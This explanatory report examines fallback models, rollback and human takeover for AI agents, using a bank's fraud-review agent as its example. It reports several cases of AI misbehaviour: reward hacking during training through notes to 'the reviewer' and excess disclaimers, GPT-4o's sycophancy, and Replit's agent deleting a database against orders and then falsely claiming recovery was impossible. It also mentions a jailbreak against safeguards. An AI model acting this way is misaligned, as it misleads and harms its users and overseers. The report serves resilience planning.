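At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session may contain one request or hundreds, so this figure doesn't give the share of requests. It also covers very different kinds of work. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, and it still tells people who work in cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of trials in a test of command-line tasks switched to Opus 4.8.

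The share has also changed since the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier the company added in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August the company narrowed its biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's own tests. A deployer therefore can't measure its diversion rate once and rely on the result. The bank's rate might be higher than it expects, because the classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads. A customer's complaint with a suspicious attachment could trigger a switch even if the bank's own instructions are harmless.

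The *System Card* allows a rough estimate of the quality lost through diversion, because it gives results for the model without diversion (Mythos 5), the model with diversion (Fable 5) and the substitute alone (Opus 4.8).

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier repairs) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
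| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

Diversion lowered scores only slightly in three of the four tests. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the whole gap came from the 20.9% of trials that switched, those trials scored about 18 points lower on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209), although the two models' overall scores differ by only 5.3 points.

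One possible reason for the difference is that Opus 4.8 had to continue tasks that another model had begun, which may be harder than starting afresh. The diverted tasks may also have been ones at which it was unusually weak. Or the difference may be mostly chance. Anthropic ran 445 trials each for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and two organisations that tested GPT-5.5 on this benchmark with the same software got scores of 81 and 83. The result is a reason for deployers to test handovers in the middle of a task, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much they reduce performance.

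If a provider withdraws the main model completely, the Opus 4.8 column gives the substitute's scores. How much performance is lost depends heavily on the job. Opus 4.8, the older model, is almost as good as Fable 5 at operating a computer, but on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks, it scored 13.4 against Fable 5's 29.3. The bank can't infer from any of these tests how well Opus 4.8 would review card payments.

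They also do not separate the model's weakness from the effect of a badly fitting prompt. The bank could do this by running the older model on 1,000 past payments whose outcomes it knows, once with the current prompt and once with a prompt written for the older model. The difference between the two runs is the loss that the bank can avoid by preparing a prompt in advance. The remaining gap between the second run and the newer model's results is the loss from using a weaker model.

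### The supply of older models

An older model can serve as a substitute only while someone still runs it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted substitutes for each of its models. Fable 5 has two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 has only Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 has only Sonnet 5. If Anthropic retired Opus 4.8 without changing the list, Opus 5 would have no permitted substitute. Providers routinely retire old models because keeping them available takes up processors and staff time.

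Substitutes can also change while the main model stays the same. By August 2026 Anthropic was sending Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Customers who let Anthropic choose the substitute get such changes automatically. This saves them work, but the bank might then rely on a model it has never tested. If the bank names Opus 4.8 as its substitute, it will keep getting that model until Anthropic retires it.

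The bank can protect itself from both problems by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers. It then has to supply the processors and maintain the software around the model for as long as it wants the fallback to work.

### When the substitute has the same fault

A substitute is useless if whatever disabled the main system disables it too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and they often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*. Let *Q* be the probability that each of two systems fails, and let *β* be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. The probability that both fail is then approximately

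*βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²*

Suppose a main system and its substitute each fail with a probability of 1%, and 10% of those failures have shared causes. The probability that both fail is then 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%. The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If all failures were independent, the probability would be 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. So if a bank's main system fails, the substitute will also fail in about 11% of cases, compared with 1% if failures were independent.

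Adding more substitutes hardly helps if they share the same weakness. If shared causes disable all the systems, adding a third of the same kind lowers the probability that all fail together only from 0.11% to 0.10%. Keeping two systems but reducing *β*, the share of failures that have a common cause, from 10% to 1% lowers it to 0.02%. A customer who names both of Fable 5's permitted substitutes gains some protection if one of them refuses or is overloaded, but almost none if Anthropic's whole service fails.

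The 10% is only an illustration. *β* for a pair of AI models depends on the type of failure, so an estimate based on past outages is of little use for a new kind of attack. The model also assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker can look for an input that defeats both systems.

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

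The 60% measures how often the models agree when both are wrong. It is not a value of *β*, which also depends on how often one model is right when the other fails. Still, the study weakens the case for simply buying a second model from a competitor. A second provider protects the bank against the first one's outages, and usually against orders that apply to only one company, but it offers less protection against payment patterns that strong models tend to misread in the same way.

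Anthropic's tests provide evidence about other shared weaknesses. The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this acceptable because the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but if the ability had been dangerous, Opus 4.8 would have had it too.

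An older model is not necessarily harder to manipulate. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests than Opus 4.8. If a provider responded to a spreading jailbreak by moving everyone to the older model, attackers might succeed more easily, although the weaker model could do less for them.

A substitute model may also share the misalignment of the model it replaces. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 overall. That is reassuring if the tests are sound, but anyone who comes to suspect that Anthropic's training methods produce hidden goals has reason to suspect both models. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 partly on data generated by other models, a common practice that can pass flaws from one model to another. Before choosing a substitute to guard against misalignment, a deployer would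 need to know how its provider trained it and which other models contributed to the training.

### Narrow systems, ordinary software and isolated backups

The bank can reduce shared faults further by choosing a substitute that works differently, such as a narrow model trained only to score payments for fraud. This model can't write emails or issue refunds. Because it takes in only amounts, places and times, it can't follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a message. It also can't read a customer's explanation, so a person has to handle the cases that depend on one.

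Ordinary software is more limited still, but its behaviour is easier to predict. The bank's old fraud rules might hold any payment above £500 to a new foreign merchant. Fraudsters can learn such a rule and send £490, and the rule will annoy honest travellers. But staff can read it, test it and see why it held a payment. It also runs on cheap computers, so the bank can keep it running and ready to take over. The fallback options in Microsoft's guidance are a person or an automated system, such as a previous technology or a simpler version of the model.

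Even these substitutes can fail together with the agent. If both use the same customer database, corrupted data will affect both. If the bank has used the AI system to maintain the old rules, a fault in the AI may already have introduced errors into them. Microsoft also warns of fallbacks that start too late to help or that can't fix the original problem. A rules engine fed with wrong account balances would be an example of the second kind.

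An isolated backup has its own servers, passwords and copy of the data, none of which the agent can access. This gives the best protection against an intruder or an agent that tries to prevent its own replacement. But isolation reduces speed. A backup that receives data once a day may have no record of cards stolen yesterday. A hot standby avoids this delay by receiving every payment as it arrives, but it also receives every corrupted record. The bank could compromise by sending payments to the backup through a one-way connection and keeping earlier copies of the data in case the latest is corrupted.

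### When a trusted model is too weak

Scher pointed out that as AI improves, the last model people still trust may be too weak for the job. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that this could be a serious problem for some work. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best widely available model until Fable 5 arrived, but it did less than half as well as Fable 5 on the hardest programming tasks.

However, a substitute only has to be good enough for the task. If an older model can sort a set of payments acceptably in 2026, it can sort the same payments just as well in 2031. The objection is stronger where the task gets harder. Fraudsters will use newer models too, and an older model that could catch last year's fraud may miss this year's. Scher's example of a company that returns to an older model for cyber-defence is particularly difficult, because the attackers may be using the model the company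 no longer trusts.

Firms also make it harder to return to an older model when they give a better one longer and more complicated jobs. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over its other models is greatest on such jobs. If the bank merges fraud review, refunds and complaints into a single agent, an older model may be unable to run the combined service, even though it could have handled each part separately. The bank can preserve its fallback by keeping the parts separate, although this is less convenient.

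When the substitute is clearly weaker, the bank can limit the service to what the substitute can handle. The older model might approve only payments below £100 to merchants the customer has used before and leave the rest for people to review. A company defending its network could disconnect less important systems so that the weaker model has less to monitor. Customers would notice the reduced service, but it would be safer than giving a weak model the full authority of the model it replaced.

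A trusted substitute can also be a new model that developers train for one job, give few permissions and test thoroughly on that job. This is probably the better long-term option for services such as payment review, where the task is narrow and there are many past cases. It is much harder for open-ended work such as software engineering, where the main model is useful because of its breadth, which a narrow substitute lacks.

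## Rollback: undoing an update and undoing actions

If an update makes the bank's agent issue wrong refunds, returning to last week's model will prevent more of them but won't bring back the money already paid. The bank may have to undo changes in three places. The first is the model, a file of weights that the provider can replace with an older one. The second is the surrounding software, including prompts, permissions, code and settings, which the bank can restore if it kept earlier versions. The third is customers' accounts and inboxes, which the agent's actions have changed.

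### Withdrawing a model

On Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the previous model first, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman included in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

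OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account three days later, it admitted that some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and the few people who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company trusted these results over the testers' impressions.

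The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. This weakened the A/B test, which used the same kind of rating to judge the result, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval.

Some users had the faulty model for about five days, and the reversal took only one of those days, so earlier detection would have helped more than a faster switch. The bank couldn't leave its agent running for 24 hours during a reversal, since the agent would review another 144,000 payments in that time. It would have to stop the agent before restoring the older model.

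A developer can also roll back a model before anyone outside the company uses it. During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at that point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before this behaviour began.

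Anthropic also changed the training tasks, because a model restored from the checkpoint would probably have learned the same tricks again from the old ones. Anthropic lost only three days to the rollback because staff noticed the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did not detect a tendency to cheat on tasks until late in training, when returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant discarding far more work.

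Both companies had kept the earlier version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested what happens without one, using an agent whose behaviour depended on its prompt. When the researchers restored a saved copy of the old prompt, the agent behaved as before, apart from the normal variation between runs. They then hid the old prompt and had an AI optimiser write a replacement. The replacement did not restore the original behaviour, and scored about 0.16 lower on a scale where running the unchanged agent twice scored 0.95. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test covered only three similar replacements, on different tasks from those used for the saved copy. But keeping the old prompt costs almost nothing, so the bank has no reason to rely on reconstructing it.

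### Restoring software and settings

*Version pinning* means specifying the exact version of a model or program that a service uses, instead of accepting whatever is newest. A provider's update then can't change the service unannounced, and the bank knows which versions to restore. The bank needs to pin a set of versions that work together, because restoring last month's model while keeping this month's prompt and refund tool creates a combination that nobody has tested.

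In a *staged release*, the new version first handles a small share of the work. Suppose a new version of the bank's agent wrongly refunds one payment in 200. It would issue 30 wrong refunds an hour if it handled every payment, but only about one every three hours if it handled 1% of them. The bank would lose much less money but take longer to notice a fault, so each stage has to last long enough for errors to appear.

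Going back to older software can also make a failure worse, as it did at the broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, reports that Knight had written new code for the router that sent its customers' orders to the market. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

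Technicians installed the new code in stages from July 27, but missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

While staff searched for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order does not include a figure for the loss caused by the attempted repair. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under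 its market access rule.

The old code had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag, and orders were still carrying it when Knight restored that code. The staged installation gave little protection because the trading programme that used the flag began only on August 1, so the early stages never tested the new code on the orders it was written for. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

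For the bank, this means suspending refunds before restoring anything. It should then test the older version on a sample of today's payments, with its ability to act switched off, because a version that worked in March may misread a payment type that the bank introduced in May.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers use two measures to describe how well an organisation can restore its data. The *recovery point* is the moment to which the data can be restored, and anything recorded later is lost unless another record exists. The *recovery time* is how long the restoration takes. Organisations usually set a limit for each in advance.

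Suppose the bank copies its case records every hour on the hour. At 10:50 the agent begins to corrupt them, and staff notice at 11:20. The 11:00 copy already contains errors, so the bank has to restore the 10:00 copy. It loses 80 minutes of work, or 8,000 decisions. If the restore takes 40 minutes, another 4,000 payments will be waiting when it finishes.

A *log*, which lists every change in order, can reduce the loss. The bank restores the 10:00 copy and replays the 5,000 sound decisions the agent made before 10:50, so only the last 3,000 need another review. This works if the agent cannot alter the log and staff can tell when the errors began. More frequent copies would help less than expected, because the age of the last clean copy depends on how long staff take to notice the fault.

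The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers who study agent memory have not adopted these measures. They design rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well the mechanisms work. The survey proposes deliberately corrupting an agent's stored data, then recording how often recovery succeeds, how much data is lost and what resources recovery uses.

### Undoing what the agent did

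Databases have long used *transactions* to avoid half-finished work. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the bank's software takes £180 from the refund account and then crashes before crediting the customer, the database cancels the withdrawal. But a transaction protects only the systems that take part in it, and other users may have to wait for the records it is using. A transaction that stayed open for hours while the agent investigated a complaint could hold up much of the bank's other work.

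*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes breaking such long transactions into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the steps already taken, normally in reverse order. For example, if the agent blocks a card, issues a refund and then fails to order a new card, the bank would first recover the refund and then unblock the card.

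Compensation doesn't erase what happened between an action and its reversal. Other people and programs can see each step as soon as it finishes, and the customer may already have spent the refund. The bank can therefore undo some of the agent's actions more fully than others.

| The agent's act | How far the bank can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a payment | Reversible: the bank lifts the block | Usually nothing, unless the block has already turned the customer away at a till |
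| Issuing a refund | Compensable: the bank reclaims the £180 | Two entries on the statement, a dispute, or a loss if the money has gone |
| Sending an email that the customer reads | Irreversible: the bank can only send a correction | What the customer learned, and anything she did because of it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The bank's records can satisfy the first condition for all three acts in the table. The refund fails the second if the customer has to agree to return the money, and the email fails the third once she has read it.

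Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes of reversibility. They placed 115 in the least reversible class, which is 57% of the 203 tools that do more than read information. These labels are drafts and may overstate how reversible the tools are. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help and approved 148 ratings, of which 67 put the tool in a less reversible class than the draft label had and six put it in a more reversible one.

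Their experiments with files and databases show that a restoration can work correctly and still erase someone else's work. After an agent and another writer had both edited a file, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's changes. A method that merged the versions kept those changes if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, the bank would lose a customer's new address if she reported it at noon and the bank then restored her record from that morning.

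Restoring the agent's own memory can also make it repeat an action. An agent returned to a checkpoint from before it issued a refund may issue the refund again, as a substitute model might after a switch in mid-answer. *Always-On Agents* describes attacks that exploit this, and others in which a restored agent regains a permission that should have lapsed. The remedy it reports is a separate record of irreversible effects, which the agent's software checks before repeating any step.

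Several research systems build compensation into AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that lists the actions taken and reverses them if necessary. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has run. For common acts such as refunds, the bank can avoid this problem by writing and testing the reversal procedure itself beforehand.

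### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin, who described the incident publicly, had told it to make no changes without his permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

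The data survived because Replit kept a copy that the agent had not destroyed. The agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and a less persistent user might have believed it. Operators should practise restoring data beforehand to find out whether it works, rather than ask the agent during an emergency.

### How well agents repair their own errors

Two studies from late 2026 measured whether agents can recover from failures without damaging anything else. They tested different problems, and neither had encouraging results.

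In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that AI agents had made in simulated work, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software reported success, so nothing alerted the agent to the mistake. They restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models continue from there. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, finished the task, left protected data intact and, if the task involved a user, told the user about the mistake.

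The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and in 27% when it received a repair plan. The averages across all 12 models were 2% and 5%. Telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference for most of them. Ten of the models were open-weight, some of them small, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Some errors also could not be repaired. On the telecom and app-control tasks where the researchers had shown that a repair existed, the best model recovered in 54% of runs with a plan.

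An agent can complete its task and still leave damage unrepaired. In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. Even when the test software corrected the error itself, the agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If the bank's staff reverse a refund while the agent is still working on the case, they also need to stop the agent from issuing it again.

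*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which the agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. In one example, an agent charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge her twice. Two small open-weight models completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. After a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When they simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

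The same researchers also tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four tasks where they could vary when the failure occurred. The table shows how often the models recovered.

| Method | Failure before the change | Failure partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

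Checking first helped considerably once a change had begun, but it often failed when the change was only half complete. Sometimes the agent couldn't see the partial result, and sometimes it saw the result but had no permitted way to repair it.

The largest improvement came from changing the services the agents used. Each request can carry an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When the commercial models attached keys but only some services checked them, recovery from lost confirmations across all 12 tasks was 33%. When Sah and colleagues made every service check them, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The bank can build this check into its payment service without waiting for a better model. The check protects against repeating a correct refund, but it does not prevent or reverse a wrong one.

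### Holding back acts that nobody can undo

Dokme and colleagues examined 30 software-tool histories step by step and could pinpoint nine errors where repair became impossible. In all nine, it became impossible as soon as the agent took the wrong action. No recovery method helps after such an action, but the bank can gain time by delaying the effects of the agent's decisions. For example, if an email waits in an outbox for an hour, the bank can delete it before it is sent.

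If the agent takes *r* wrong actions an hour, staff notice after *d* hours, and each action is delayed by *h* hours, then *r* × (*d* − *h*) wrong actions take effect before staff notice, or none if *h* is at least as long as *d*. Suppose the agent issues 60 wrong refunds an hour and staff notice after two hours. Without a delay, 120 refunds have gone out by then. A one-hour delay reduces that to 60, and the bank can cancel the other 60. A two-hour delay would let the bank cancel all 120, but it would be too short for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which took OpenAI days to recognise.

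Batching lets staff check the total before anything is sent. If the bank normally sends 60 refunds an hour and the next batch contains 120, someone can investigate first. Knight had no comparable check on whether the orders leaving its router matched those coming in.

A delay mostly hurts people whose cases are correct. A customer who needs her £180 refund for rent still has to wait. Staff and other programs also have to know that the refund is pending, or they may tell her that she has already received it. If the bank stops the agent, it has to clear the held actions too.

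Human approval before each irreversible act is safer than a timer if the reviewers pay attention, but it adds work. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. No reviewers took part, so the result doesn't show whether people would have made good decisions. At the bank, if 1% of payments led to a refund or an email, a reviewer would get 60 requests an hour.

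The bank can limit these drawbacks by setting a separate delay for each type of action. A warning that someone else is using a customer's card should go out immediately, even though the bank can't unsend it, because a late warning is of little use. Most refunds can wait an hour, and a letter closing an account can wait until the next day.

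## Human takeover: time, skill and staffing

If the bank has no model it trusts, people have to review the payments. At 3 a.m., an alert goes to the duty manager's phone. She has to notice it, work out which payments the agent has already decided and which are waiting, and get the first reviewers to act. The takeover is complete only when the service is stable again, with the queue no longer growing and wrong decisions back within their usual limits. If noticing the alert takes 5 minutes, understanding the situation takes 20, and the first decision takes another 5, then 3,000 payments are waiting by the end of those 30 minutes. Whether the reviewers ever catch up depends on how many there are and how well they can still do the work.

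### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have studied takeover times closely in cars. A partly automated car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over, usually with a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver has to notice this request, look at the road, choose a response, return hands and feet to the controls, and then brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the request, or from the hazard if the car gave no request, to the driver's first intervention.

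The 520 mean takeover times from the studies averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The shortest mean was 0.69 seconds and the longest was 19.79 seconds. These means are for groups of drivers under different conditions, so they don't show how long the slowest individuals took. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants could have taken much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

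By comparing conditions within the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated what lengthens or shortens the mean.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having a long time to respond instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having closed eyes beforehand (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
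| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a long takeover doesn't always mean they couldn't have acted sooner. The longest mean takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The effect of a second attempt is more useful to an operator because it suggests even one rehearsal helps.

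A safe design has to allow much more than 2.72 seconds. Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues judged that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds was adequate. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and only five studies used a real car. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first intervention, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. The results therefore cover noticing, understanding and acting, but not stabilising the car.

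The bank's reviewers will need minutes to take over, while drivers need seconds, and nobody has pooled comparable measurements for office work. The bank can still copy the cheap measures, which are an audible alarm and at least one practice run for everyone on call.

### Stopping without waiting for a person

At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. If the driver is asleep, or the car has no driver, the car needs a way to make itself safe. Vehicle engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. On the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE, a level 3 car may depend on a driver to respond to its takeover request, but a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition even if nobody responds.

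To stop safely, the car has to recognise that it can't continue, keep enough steering, braking and sensing to finish the manoeuvre, and find somewhere to stop. A parking space is better than a hard shoulder, which is better than a traffic lane, but if the fault has disabled most of the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous choice.

The bank could prepare something similar. When the agent stops, ordinary software would approve small payments to familiar merchants and hold the rest until human reviewers arrive. Instead of a few seconds, the reviewers would have as long as customers can tolerate the hold, perhaps an hour. But the hold is safe only for a limited time, and it becomes less tolerable as it affects more customers.

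### Whether people can still do the work

Reviewers who arrive in time may have lost skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

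In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors still performed many examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

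This was an observational comparison, so something else that changed that winter may explain part of the drop. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed capacity at the centres. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Doctors may have been busier, and the extra patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had without it before it was introduced. Either declining skill or a change in the patients could explain that. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance.

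*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), got a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

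The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear some time after the AI is withdrawn. The Polish result would then be the better guide to the first day of an outage and the Norwegian result to later weeks, since an average over many examinations can hide a poor start. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they never relied on the AI, which had not improved their detection. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

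Concern about pilots is older. Fortune (2025), in its report on the Polish study, cites earlier evidence that aviation professionals have relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. The fear is that a crew formally in charge of an aircraft might struggle to fly it by hand when the automation suddenly drops out. Both time and skill are then a problem, because a pilot who has not been following the flight closely has to understand the situation before using a skill that may be rusty.

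The bank can guard against both by having its reviewers decide a random sample of payments every week without seeing the agent's answer. If 30 reviewers each spend an hour a week on this and decide 20 payments, they will decide 600 a week. This keeps them in practice and shows the bank how their decisions compare with the agent's.

### How many people the bank needs

A reviewer who decides 20 payments an hour has three minutes for each. To review 6,000 an hour, the bank needs 300 reviewers working at once. Keeping that many at work day and night, at 40 hours a week each, takes 300 × 168 ÷ 40 = 1,260 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Few banks would employ so many people just in case the agent stops. If the bank has 30 reviewers on call instead, they can decide 600 payments an hour, or 10% of the total.

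The remaining 90% can't wait for review, because the queue would grow by 5,400 payments an hour and reach 43,200 after eight hours. Even if no more payments arrived, the 30 reviewers would need 72 hours to clear it. The bank therefore has to decide most payments by a fixed rule and reserve its reviewers for the cases where their judgement matters most.

One way to rank the cases is by expected loss, which is the amount at stake multiplied by the probability of fraud. A £2,000 payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of £100, while a £60 payment with a 50% chance has an expected loss of £30, so reviewers check the larger payment first. If the top tenth of payments carries 60% of the total expected loss, 30 reviewers who review that tenth can address 60% of the expected loss.

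But the probabilities would normally come from the agent that the bank has just stopped, so the ranking needs another source, such as the old fraud rules or a cruder measure like the amount and whether the customer has used the merchant before. Ranking by money also puts a customer who needed the blocked £60 for the week's food near the bottom. The bank could reserve a few reviewers for customers who phone.

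A substitute reduces the number of people needed, and people make a weak substitute more acceptable. If the old rules can settle 85% of payments well enough, 900 an hour remain, which 45 reviewers can handle at 20 an hour each. With 30 reviewers, the rules would have to settle 90%. The rate of 20 an hour may be too high. Reviewers who are used to reading the agent's summary of each case may manage only 12 an hour without it, and 30 of them would then cover 6% of payments.

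### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a shortage of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the team of "fleet response" agents who respond to the cars' requests.

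Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars at first treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and drove on. By evening they were reaching more dark junctions and sending more requests for checks. The agents took longer to answer, and some cars stopped at junctions to wait.

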